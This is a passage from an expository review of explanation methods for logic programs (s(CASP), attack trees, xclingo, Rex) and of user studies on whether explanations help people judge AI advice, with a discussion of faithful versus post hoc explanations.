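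Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, explain how s(CASP) constructs these rules. Here is the construction for the laboratory, with the rules extended to cover any visitor. The first step combines all the rules for entering and reads "if" as "if and only if":

enter ↔ (trained ∧ ¬suspended) ∨ escorted

The second step negates both sides:

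¬enter ↔ ¬(trained ∧ ¬suspended) ∧ ¬escorted

The third applies De Morgan's laws, which turn a negated "and" into an "or" of negations, and a negated "or" into an "and":

¬enter ↔ (¬trained ∨ suspended) ∧ ¬escorted

s(CASP) then splits this formula into rules and does the same for every other statement in the program. In these rules, "not" still means that the system cannot prove the statement.

- X may not enter if Rule 1 fails for X and Rule 2 fails for X.
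- Rule 1 fails for X if X is not trained.
- Rule 1 also fails for X if X is trained and suspended.
- Rule 2 fails for X if X is not escorted.
- X is not trained if X did not pass the course.
- X did not pass the course if X is not Ana.
- X is not escorted if X is not Ana.

The last two rules come from the facts, since Ana is the only person recorded as having passed the course or having an escort. No fact or rule implies that anyone is suspended, so "not suspended" holds for everyone.

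To explain why Ben may not enter, s(CASP) can now use ordinary backward chaining on the dual rules. The result is a justification tree, which in English looks like this:

- There is no evidence that Ben may enter, because
  - Rule 1 fails for Ben, because
    - there is no evidence that Ben is trained, because
      - there is no evidence that Ben passed the course, because
        - Ben is not Ana;
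  - and Rule 2 fails for Ben, because
    - there is no evidence that Ben has an escort, because
      - Ben is not Ana.

The search failed because Ben is not Ana, the only person who passed the course. If a hundred people had passed, the proof would have to show that Ben is none of them. The dual rules can also answer a query that doesn't name a visitor, such as "Who may not enter?" The answer is anyone except Ana.

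The first step of the construction is the weak point, because s(CASP) treats the original rules for when a visitor may enter as a complete list of the ways to enter. If the course records are a week behind, Ben's tree will look just as convincing, but its conclusion may be wrong.

### One reason per rule

Suppose Ben is also suspended. The tree still mentions only his lack of training, because the dual rule about suspension applies only to people who are trained. Arias and colleagues add such conditions to avoid unnecessary searching and redundant explanations. They suggest making it optional to generate every reason, since doing so takes more time. Without the full list, Ben could take the course and still be refused because of his suspension.

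If a statement depends on itself through a loop with an odd number of negations, s(CASP) abandons that line of search because it would lead to a contradiction, but if the number is even, s(CASP) may assume the statement. In the donkey example, the tree gives the donkey's age and then states that there is no evidence that the donkey is a musician, because "it is assumed" that the donkey is sold. This reason is circular, but the program does leave the choice open, and the word "assumed" shows where s(CASP) made it.

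The tree also shows that the answer respects the program's constraints, which are statements that certain things can't be true together. In one example, Bob stays home on Mondays and shouldn't go to the opera on a day when a friend brings her baby, and she brings the baby on Tuesday. If asked when Bob can go, s(CASP) answers "any day except Monday and Tuesday" and includes the check of the constraint about the baby in its justification.

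### Putting the tree into English

s(CASP) has default English patterns, such as "there is no evidence that" for "not". Programmers can replace them with a directive called `#pred`. For the laboratory, one might write:

`#pred not trained(X) :: 'there is no record that @(X) is trained'.`

The system replaces the marker `@(X)` with the visitor's name. Different cases of the same statement can have different patterns, and the patterns don't affect the reasoning.

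However, the English patterns that programmers write can affect the meaning of an explanation. For Bob, the default text is that there is no evidence that "home" holds, while the programmers' own pattern reads "Bob does not stay at home", which is a different claim. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains that showing a statement is false takes explicit rules for its falsity, and a failed proof is not enough. A pattern that blurs the two makes missing records look like proof that the statement is false. s(CASP) supports both kinds of negation, so a laboratory could add a rule that people who failed the course are untrained.

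Four options control the length of the tree.

| Option | What the tree shows |
|---|---|
| short | Only the statements the programmer selected |
| mid | Also the other statements defined in the program |
| long | Everything, including the dual rules' internal steps |
| neg, with short or mid | Also the "no evidence" versions of the displayed statements |

Ben's tree consists almost entirely of "no evidence" lines, so the mid option without neg would leave him with practically no explanation.

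### Heart failure, and the cost of explaining

Arias and colleagues tested the trees on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of rules. In their example, the program recommends ACE inhibitors, drugs that relax the blood vessels. The positive reasons are the stage of the disease and a diagnosis based on the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, here 0.35.

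The tree also shows that the program found no evidence that the drug is dangerous for this patient, because it found no evidence of a history of angioedema (a type of swelling) or of a current or planned pregnancy. It shows that the program chose diuretics to go with the ACE inhibitors and discarded two incompatible treatments. A doctor can check all of this, and the line about pregnancy is especially useful if nobody has asked the patient about it.

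The query took 340 milliseconds without a justification. Producing the justification tree made it between 6% and 15% slower, depending on the format and the level of detail. That is a small slowdown, but it was measured on one query to one program. *An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) addresses the separate problem of speeding up the search itself. It analyses programs before they run and uses the results to improve s(CASP)'s performance.

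### Attack trees

Schulz and Toni explain an answer set after a solver has found it. In their example, Dr Smith wants to give a short-sighted patient, Peter, laser surgery. Smith's decision support system recommends implanting intraocular lenses instead, and the answer set doesn't contain laser surgery.

The method translates the program into assumption-based argumentation, turning every condition "not x" into an assumption whose contrary is x. Schulz and Toni prove that each answer set then corresponds to a stable extension, a set of arguments that doesn't attack itself and attacks every argument outside it. An attack tree starts with an argument for the statement in question and labels each argument "+" if it is in the extension and "−" if it isn't. The tree shows all the attackers of a "+" argument below it, but only one attacker of a "−" argument, which must come from the extension.

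The tree for laser surgery has two arguments:

- **−** Peter should have laser surgery, because he is short-sighted, assuming that he is not short of money and is not getting corrective lenses.
  - **+** Peter is short of money, because he is a student, assuming that his parents are not rich.

Nothing in the program indicates that his parents are rich, so the second argument holds and the first fails. This shows Dr Smith which assumption to question. The tree for intraocular lenses is larger because it has to include an answer to every objection: the cost rules out laser surgery, Peter's love of sport rules out glasses, and his fear of touching his eyes rules out contact lenses.

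A second explanation for rejecting laser surgery is that Peter is getting corrective lenses. But the program recommends lenses only if he isn't having laser surgery, so this explanation is circular. The definition allows either tree. For the same patient, s(CASP) gives the reason about money because the dual rule for that reason comes first.

An attack tree for an accepted statement is a dispute tree. For a rejected statement, the part below the root is a dispute tree for the argument that defeated the statement. Attack trees can thus explain why a statement was rejected, while Fan and Toni's method explains only why arguments hold.

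Attack trees are less helpful in Ben's case. Nothing supports the claim that he is trained or escorted, so there is no argument for letting him in and nothing to attack. The only available tree is for "Ben may not enter", an assumption without attackers, so it has a single node. Attack trees work well when an exception defeats a claim, but they can't show which condition is missing when a claim has no supporting argument.

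### xclingo

xclingo, which Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, introduced, lets programmers decide what an explanation contains. They write annotations as comments in the program, so an ordinary solver ignores them. `trace` attaches a sentence to a statement, `mute` hides the reasons that lead through it, and `show_trace` selects the statements to explain.

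*Explanation Graphs for Stable Models of Labelled Logic Programs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023) describes the second version. It takes an answer set that the solver clingo has found and runs clingo again on a new program, which assigns each true statement a rule that supports it. The rules must not support one another in a circle.

One xclingo example uses a database of weddings and divorces in which a person is single if the program can't prove that they are married. The explanation for why Brad is single is that "we couldn't prove" he is married. If the programmer removes one `mute` annotation, xclingo instead explains that Brad is single because he wed Angelina in 2014. That derivation is correct, because the rule for "single" applies only to persons, and the program derives that Brad is a person only from his name appearing in a wedding. Without the annotation, xclingo also gives 32 explanations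 instead of one.

xclingo leaves "not" conditions out of its explanations. Cabalar and Muñiz defend this with a lamp that someone switches on at step 0. If we ask why it is on at step 100, an explanation with negative conditions may list every way in which nobody switched it off. They would save such information for questions like "why is the lamp not off?", which xclingo doesn't answer.

They are right about the lamp. But in the heart-failure program, xclingo left out the checks for danger that a doctor may want to see. It also has no explanation for Ben, because it explains only true statements. A programmer could add a rule that refuses anyone who can't be shown to be allowed in, and attach a sentence to it. Ben would then get an explanation, but it would not mention the course or the escort.

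The first version of xclingo was also slow, taking 1 minute 53 seconds on the heart-failure query, compared with 0.35 seconds for s(CASP). The program has 1,024 answer sets because treatments unrelated to the query can be included or left out. xclingo went through all of them, while s(CASP) needed only the part of the program relevant to the query. The second version of xclingo finds explanations on demand, so this comparison doesn't show how the current tools differ.

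### Which explanations follow the search?

| | s(CASP) | Attack trees | xclingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A query | A finished answer set | A finished answer set |
| Why may Ben not enter? | Both rules fail, with a reason for each | No argument supports letting him in | No explanation |
| Why may a trained but suspended visitor with no escort not enter? | Rule 1 fails on the suspension, Rule 2 on the escort | The suspension defeats the argument from training | No explanation |
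| Follows the solver's search? | Yes, the successful part | No | No |

Eiter and colleagues class most ASP explanation methods as post hoc, because they reconstruct reasoning that leads to a known result. s(CASP) instead builds its tree during the search that finds the answer. The tree leaves out failed branches, though, and includes steps that use dual rules no programmer wrote. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) points out that whether those steps are sound depends on the dual rules, the consistency checks and the search procedure together.

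Schulz and Toni's method works the same way whether a solver found the answer set or a person found it by trial and error, so its explanations can't describe how either of them found it. The survey lists xclingo as dependent on a solver, but xclingo uses clingo to build the explanation and doesn't read a record of clingo's first search. Cabalar and Muñiz prove that xclingo's graphs are correct, which means that the rules in them support the answer, but not that the solver used those rules to find it.

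The drawback of following the search is narrower language support. The survey compares tools on four common extensions of ASP, including rules that offer a choice and conditions that count things. s(CASP) supports none of the four, while xclingo supports two. Someone whose problem needs those extensions may have to accept a reconstructed explanation.

### What would have to change?

Ben may care more about how to get in than about the search, and some methods address that directly. Eiter and colleagues describe one that explains why a program reached one result *rather than* another. Suppose we add a constraint that no donkey over 21 can be a musician. If someone asks why the 25-year-old donkey is sold rather than becoming a musician, the explanation gives the rules that led to the sale and identifies the constraint to remove.

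*Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026) looks for changes to facts instead, in a rule language for databases. A fact is an actual cause of a true answer if we can delete some set of other facts without changing the answer, but deleting this fact as well makes the answer false. If we delete the record of Ana's course, she may still enter, but if we then delete the fact that she has an escort, she may not. So the escort is a cause of her being allowed in, even though the system never tried Rule 2. The paper extends this approach to answers that are false or undefined.

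Recording either a pass or an escort for Ben would change the answer. If he is suspended, recording only a pass would not change it, and his s(CASP) tree left this out.

### Which failed condition to mention

Bench-Capon and Leng (2015), in *Developing Heuristics for the Argument Based Explanation of Negation in Logic Programs*, argue that listing every reason a claim could not be shown doesn't convince anyone. They propose that the system instead work out why the user believes the claim and show that this reason doesn't apply. (The paper seems to belong to the Liverpool work of the early 1990s, since its references end in 1993.)

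They extend the rules for "old" to dogs. A man is old if he is over 70 and was not born in Tibet, and a dog is old if it is over 17 and not a bloodhound. Their examples need different replies.

- **Fred is a man of 55.** The user may have his age wrong, may have the age limit wrong, or may think that Fred is a dog. The system should first ask what the claim is based on. If the user has the right age, it should ask for the rule the user is applying, and then correct whichever part is wrong.
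- **Bert is a man of 87, born in Tibet.** The exception is very probably what the user has missed, so the system should state it at once.
- **Fido is a beagle of 15.** He is too young under either rule, so it doesn't matter whether the user knows he is a dog. The system should give his age, and then the limit for dogs if the user still disagrees.

The system can tell these cases apart using the labels the Liverpool group had already added to each condition. The heuristics are plausible, but they come from a few invented examples, and the paper reports no test with users.

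A fourth case is Rover, whose age is not in the knowledge base. Everyone has an age, so a failed search for his means that a fact is missing. The system should ask the user for it rather than deny that Rover is old.

This check would not help Ben. "Passed the course" is either on record or not, and a missing entry looks the same whether he failed, never enrolled, or passed last week and nobody has updated the file yet. To tell these cases apart, the laboratory would have to record a result for everyone, including the people who failed.

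## Do people understand and judge better with these explanations?

Most of the methods described so far were published without a test on users. The explanations were first meant for doctors, and Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 of them what they wanted from computer advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 worked at or near Stanford but had not. They rated 15 statements about what such a system should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the average ratings.

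| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 items. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that doctors will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses are very accurate.

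The ratings don't quite support that. A doctor who disagrees that a system should *never* be wrong may think this is too much to ask, and none of the statements made the doctors choose between a better explanation and a better diagnosis. The doctors also didn't see any explanations, so the survey measured how much they wanted explanations, not whether explanations help.

Teach and Shortliffe recommend that explanations be "understandable and persuasive". Aiming for persuasiveness is risky, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis is worse than an unpersuasive one.

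### Changing auditors' minds

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated system that performed diagnostic auditing tasks. The system explained its conclusions with traces, rule justifications and accounts of its strategy. Ye and Johnson measured how the auditors' beliefs about those conclusions changed. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed attitudes the most.

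This test measured acceptance, not how well the auditors judged. An explanation that persuades an auditor of a wrong conclusion does harm, but the test counts it the same as one that helps by persuading an auditor of a correct conclusion. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. People in such fields have little besides the explanation to go on, so greater acceptance is especially weak evidence of better judgement.

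Justifications are the most convincing type of explanation, but in a system like MYCIN they are also the least faithful. They give the reasons behind the rules, which the program did not use when it applied those rules.

In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006), Arnold, Clark and colleagues criticised earlier research for relying on simulated systems and studied how expertise affects the explanations people choose. Darlington, reviewing this work in a 2008 paper on healthcare systems, reports that experts tend to prefer traces and use them to check a conclusion or resolve a disagreement, while non-experts are more likely to use explanations to learn the subject.

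Darlington also cites evidence that people are more likely to follow a system's recommendations when it explains them, and treats this as a reason to build explanations into medical systems. This is a good reason only if the recommendations are right. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, set the better standard that an explanation should let users reject wrong advice as well as make them more willing to accept right advice.

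### Four outcomes that studies often merge

| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of clarity, or a choice between formats | Whether the reader understood anything |
| Accepting the advice | Whether people believe or follow it | Whether the advice was right |
| Understanding the system | Whether people can predict its answers or identify what affected them | Whether they would notice a mistake |
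| Catching its errors | Whether people find the faulty step or override wrong advice | Whether the explanation reports the real process |

Whether people like or accept an explanation can't show whether it is faithful. The sentence "Ana may enter because she has an escort" is faithful if the escort rule comes first in the laboratory's list, but not if the training rule does. The guard reads the same words and sees the same escort either way, so he has no reason to like the sentence less or doubt the decision more when the explanation is unfaithful.

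Asking the guard to make a prediction wouldn't show whether the explanation was faithful either. If he expects the door to stay shut when Ana comes back alone, he will be wrong whichever rule comes first. Somebody has to compare the explanation with the trace.

### Following advice when it is wrong

Several recent experiments measure separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, a distinction missing from Ye and Johnson's measure of acceptance. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then switch. Among people without AI experience who read text explanations, 76.7% switched when the system was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% switched when they were right and the system was wrong. The text was persuasive but hardly helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

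*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a similar result. Adding explanations in ordinary language led people to follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Even so, the share of cases in which people relied on the advice appropriately rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. This share can rise even if people don't get better at spotting mistakes. Suppose 75 out of 100 pieces of advice are right. At the rates above, explanations would lead people to follow about 3.5 more of the right ones and override about 0.6 fewer of the wrong ones, a net gain of about three good decisions. If the system were wrong more often, the same change in behaviour could reduce the number of good decisions.

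More persuasive explanations don't always make people more likely to follow a prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares showing people a prediction alone with adding an explanation, which a language model wrote at one of several levels of persuasiveness. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. They seemed to follow it less often when the explanation was written to be highly persuasive than when it was neutral, perhaps because they found the highly persuasive versions unconvincing.

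In the claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people relied on wrong advice. Participants could compare the explanations with the evidence, and some said that mismatches helped them understand the system's reasoning. Participants reported using the explanations somewhat less when the system was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%).

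*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people classified architectural styles with an AI system's help. When the explanations were incorrect, people and the system did worse together, and people also did worse when they later worked alone. The paper points out that experiments on wrong explanations have mostly measured joint accuracy, so the harm might come from changes in trust rather than from misunderstanding.

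### Arguments presented as a dialogue

These experiments used ordinary text, not dispute trees or other formal structures. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that showed people formal argument-based explanations and measured understanding, error detection or reliance on wrong advice. Older evidence comes from *Formalizing and Studying Dialectical Explanations in Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (Arioua, 2016), a doctoral thesis on systems with contradictory data. Such a system accepts a claim only if it holds under every way of resolving the contradictions.

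Arioua randomly divided 34 second-year computer science students into two groups of 17. Each student read seven invented situations that contained contradictions. For each one, they saw a question with the system's answer and an explanation, and rated how clear the explanation was. They then answered a new yes-or-no question about the same situation and justified their answer. One group's explanations were written as a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent, while the other group got only the arguments for or against the claim, all at once.

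| Measure | Dialogue | Arguments at once |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to new questions | 92 of 119 (77%) | 75 of 119 (63%) |
| Median clarity rating | "clear" | "so-so" |
| Average time to answer | 10.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |

The differences in accuracy and clarity were statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. The accuracy measure tests understanding, because the students had to apply the system's way of reasoning to a question it hadn't explained. But guessing would get about half the answers right, so 63% is not impressive.

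Arioua concludes that both kinds of explanation improve accuracy, but the experiment can't show this because every student got one kind or the other. It only compares the two formats, and even that comparison is uncertain because the dialogues could be much longer. In one situation, Jude might be a puma or a serpent but not both. The short explanation of why the system wouldn't accept that Jude wears sunglasses was "Because Jude is a puma", while the dialogue was 515 characters long. The extra information may have helped more than the format did.

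The new question was whether Jude wears running shoes, and the right answer was again no. Some students who had read the short explanation just repeated that Jude is a puma. A student who had read the dialogue reasoned that a serpent doesn't wear running shoes, but that Jude might be a puma, so the claim was unsafe. By that reasoning, Jude could wear running shoes only if Jude were a puma. The students who repeated the short explanation therefore seem to have got the right answer for the wrong reason, but they still received full credit for accuracy.

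### Finding mistakes in the rules

Arioua also tried explanation dialogues with two agronomists, using a knowledge base about growing durum wheat. The agronomists believed the system was automatic, but a person prepared its replies from the knowledge base. Each agronomist said whether they agreed with 18 conclusions and gave an argument for each decision. They then received counterarguments and explanations, and could object, concede or say they understood.

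The knowledge base contained 49 contradictions at the start. The first expert's contributions resolved 16 of them and the second expert's resolved 21. One contradiction was that both a straw cereal and sunflowers had grown in the field before the wheat, although the two could not be used together. One expert argued that a straw cereal encourages weeds and disease, which contradicted the aim of using fewer chemicals, so the project removed the straw cereal.

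This is useful evidence that experts can help repair a set of rules, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped. The experts gave their first arguments before they saw any reply, and no other experts reviewed the same conclusions without explanations. Both experts revised some decisions after the replies, but the thesis gives inconsistent figures for how many and doesn't test whether the new decisions were better.

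### Finding mistakes in written reasoning

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested error detection directly in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave each of 125 participants ten step-by-step solutions to school maths problems and asked whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each participant saw the solutions in one of four formats. One was the ordinary chain of thought, the plain text that a language model writes step by step before its answer. The other three were interactive, and presented the same reasoning as highlighted text, as lines of simple code, or as a graph that linked each number to the numbers used to calculate it.

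| Format | Error detection rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants also preferred the graph, so in this experiment their preference matched how well they detected errors. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the graph itself, because the interactive formats also summarised the problem and gave each variable its own colour. The researchers drew the solutions from a pool of 450 wrong and 50 correct ones. If participants saw them in that proportion, the results are little help in estimating how often a format leads people to reject sound reasoning.

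Researchers had planted the errors, such as a missing step or a mistaken unit. Participants could find them by checking the arithmetic, without knowing how a model reached its answer. A good format can therefore help people catch errors in an explanation, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

### Working out which steps mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked whether people can tell from a chain of thought how the model used it. They took maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later "target" sentence again. If the target's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on it.

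Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. In each question, a target and four earlier sentences were marked, and exactly one of the four had influenced the target. Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but it was correct only 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen-3 (20.9%).

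One example shows why the task is hard. In a problem where James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to plan what to find first instead of stating the distance. An obvious but wrong choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

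The test may underestimate readers. The original problem also gives the distance, so the model could still find it there after the researchers removed the restatement. The method counts a sentence only if removing it alone changes the target, so it misses information that appears twice. But participants did little better than guessing even though the researchers told them to look for the sentence whose removal would change the target, and each question showed how the new target would begin.

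## When is an explanation faithful, and when is it post hoc?

Readers in Levy and colleagues' experiment had the whole text and still couldn't tell which sentences had influenced the model. So checking whether an explanation is faithful takes more than careful reading, and it first requires a clear idea of what "faithful" means.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from merely convincing ones in systems that process human language. They complain that researchers often confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation may be the worst kind if the judge mistakes it for the program's real reasoning.

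They also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well people perform when they use it. A system might explain its answers by highlighting words in a text, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking explanations more, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

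Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Their argument holds for a large neural network, but the laboratory door keeps a readable trace that a person can compare with the explanation.

Builders of expert systems had a similar requirement, which they called fidelity. Moore and Paris (1991) list it first in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. Citing Swartout, they say people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. A faithful explanation could still leave out steps. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), Moore and Swartout wanted systems to plan what to tell the user, whereas the first expert systems had only paraphrased their rules.

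To ensure fidelity, Moore and Paris require the explanation facility to write its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems, but this isn't enough. The second program in the laboratory example used the same knowledge base as the door, yet it got the door's reasoning wrong when it cited Ana's escort.

### Three things to be faithful to

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) points out that fidelity needs an explicit reference object, which is what the explanation has to match. If the explanation accompanies a model's decision, the object is the logic of that decision. If a system only explains a subject, the object is the evidence and knowledge it draws on. The escort explanation matches the evidence and knowledge but not the logic of the decision.

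An explanation from a reasoning system could be faithful to at least three different things. Southwick illustrates them with a program that attributes a car's breakdown to a clogged fuel filter.

| Object | The car | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The derivation | The engine spluttered, which suggests a faulty filter | She passed the course, and there is no suspension on record |
| The search | The program checked the fuel system first, because the symptoms pointed there | The system tried Rule 1 first and never tried Rule 2 |
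| The reasons for the rules | A clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor | Nobody recorded why visitors need training |

Each row needs its own evidence. A trace is enough to check the first row. It also shows the order of the search, but not always the reason for that order. The statement about petrol is true of cars whether or not anyone had it in mind when writing the rule. To know whether it was the reason for the rule, we need a record of how people or programs wrote the rules, such as the one XPLAIN kept.

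So "because she is escorted" correctly answers the guard if he asks whether there is a good reason to let Ana in, but not if he asks why the door opened.

### Post hoc explanations can be faithful by luck

"Post hoc" describes where an explanation came from, and "faithful" describes whether it is right about the process, so an explanation can be both. Suppose the second program had happened to try the training rule first. It would have explained that Ana passed the course and is not suspended, which is exactly what opened the door. The explanation would still be post hoc, because the program found those reasons for itself without looking at the trace. (A program that translates a trace into English also runs after the conclusion, but it copies its reasons from the record.)

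MYCIN's explanations came from a real trace, but some would have become false if someone had changed the rule interpreter without updating the explanation routines.

Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that explanations from systems whose designers call them "inherently interpretable" should be tested in the same way as post hoc ones. For example, some neural networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some words than to others. Researchers used those weights as built-in explanations, but later studies cast doubt on whether the weights are faithful.

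### Rex and the line of explanation

Michael Wick and William Thompson chose to make their explanations partly post hoc, an approach they set out in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). Like the Liverpool group, they thought that traces of a system's detailed steps suited the engineers who maintain it better than the people who use it.

The system Rex is short for Reconstructive Explainer. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) and the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) outline how it works.

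1. An expert system solves the problem in its usual way. Nobody has to change its rules.
2. Rex maps what the expert system did onto a separate representation of the subject, like the account in a textbook.
3. In that representation, Rex looks for a causal chain that leads from the input data to the conclusion the expert system has already reached.
4. It presents the chain to the user as a kind of story.

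*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) uses "line of reasoning" for the path the expert system followed and "line of explanation" for the path the user sees. Designers can set how closely the line of explanation has to follow the line of reasoning. If we applied Rex to the laboratory, a "textbook" account might be that visitors may enter if either they or an escort can keep them safe. Rex could then explain Ana's entry by her training course or by her escort if the setting were loose, but a tight setting would make it base the explanation on the course, because the escort isn't in the trace.

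Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further with RIETO, a tool that ignores the trace completely. It explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe, a machine that spins the part against a cutting tool. In one session, the plan specifies a cutting insert of size 15, and the user asks why. RIETO chooses its answer like this:

1. It collects every rule about the size of inserts, including rules that recommend other sizes.
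2. It keeps the rules whose conditions it can prove from the description of the job.
3. It keeps the rules that agree with the plan.
4. It picks the rule that fits the case most specifically.

The resulting rule is that cuts with a "medium chip section" should use a square insert of size 15. When the user asks where the rule comes from, RIETO gives the title of a textbook on lathing. This answer is useful for judging whether size 15 is sensible, but RIETO cannot determine whether the planning program used the same rule.

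Wick defends reconstruction partly by comparing it to what human experts do. He writes that experts don't remember many of the details of how they solved a problem, so when asked, they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as material from textbooks. He suggests that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. His account fits Clancey's experience with physicians, who often couldn't justify the rules they followed.

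Human experts reconstruct their explanations because they have lost the details of their reasoning, whereas an expert system can keep all of them. The comparison gives us reason to expect that people will find a system's reconstructed explanations natural, but no reason to think that those explanations describe its reasoning accurately.

### What a reconstruction can hide

Suppose Ana's course record is a mistake, and a different Ana passed the course. The door opens because of that record, but a program like Rex explains that Ana has an escort. The decision is right and she does have an escort, so nobody checks the record. A week later Ana comes alone, and the door opens for her even though she is untrained. If the explanation the first time had been "because she passed the course", Ana could have told the guard that she hadn't.

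A faithful explanation can be useful because it reproduces a system's mistake. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) describes an explanation that is true to a faulty model. Such an explanation gives people a chance to notice the fault, while a post hoc reconstruction may hide it by giving a better reason than the one the model used.

Kühn and Birk ask whether a reconstructed explanation deceives the user. They accept the objection for developers, who need the trace to check that the system uses its rules correctly, but argue that users mainly need to know whether the solution is good. They distinguish three solutions: the one that works best in practice, the one the system proposes, and the one the explanation tool can best support. Users want the last two to be close to the first, and care less how close they are to each other. Kühn and Birk expect the solution the tool can best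 support to be better than the one the system proposes, because the tool examines one detail at a time and can use everything relevant, while the planner probably had to ignore some knowledge to finish at all.

This is a reasonable defence for a plan that somebody will check and use once. It is weaker for a system like the laboratory door, which makes the same kind of decision every day, because a hidden error will affect later decisions. Kühn and Birk also don't report testing whether the tool's preferred solution is better. Both programs use the same knowledge base, so a false rule in it could cause errors in both.

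Reconstruction can also expose errors. If no applicable rule agrees with the plan, RIETO reports that it can't justify the value and lists the rules that recommend something else. Wick suggests that a system that learned rules from experience could try to justify them afterwards, and might find exceptions it had missed.

He also suggests that a system could assign much higher confidence to a hypothesis that several methods support. This is safe only if the methods rely on different evidence. If a reconstruction found the same evidence again and the system counted it as new, MYCIN's formula for combining certainties would raise a hypothesis's certainty from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96.

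Barzilay and colleagues object, on more practical grounds, that Rex has to repeat much of the expert system's work. Their own program, the Security Assistant, recommends ways to protect computer systems. A designer prepares a second set of concepts for explaining things to people, and the expert system fills them in *while* it reasons. The explanation can then use concepts that the rules don't use and still come from the run that produced the recommendation.

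### Leaving out, reordering, merging and adding

Even explanations that come from the trace usually differ from it. According to *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, leaving out detail makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as what remains is true of the reference object. This rule is useful but incomplete, because readers also draw conclusions from what an explanation leaves out.

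Southwick describes Joshi and Webber's research on conversation, which explains why. When a speaker leaves out something that listeners would expect the speaker to know and mention, they take it to be false. This is much like negation as failure, with the listener doing the reasoning. "Ana may enter because she passed the course" is true, but a guard who hears only that will reasonably conclude that nothing else matters, and will be surprised when the door stays shut for a colleague who passed the course and was then suspended.

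An omission is therefore harmless if readers will fill the gap correctly or don't need to fill it. Designers have tried several ways of predicting this. TEIRESIAS, a program by Randall Davis, could leave out rules with high certainty factors because it treated them as common knowledge. But a rule can be certain and still be unfamiliar to most people, like MYCIN's rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. Another program, BLAH, cut off the reasoning below a chosen depth. For Ana, that could leave "she is trained and not suspended" and hide the course record, which contained the mistake.

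The Security Assistant's designers also specified which statements depend on others. An explanation may include the fact that a defence prevents an attack only if it also includes the fact that the attack causes damage. Readers who don't know about the damage would have no reason to care about the attack.

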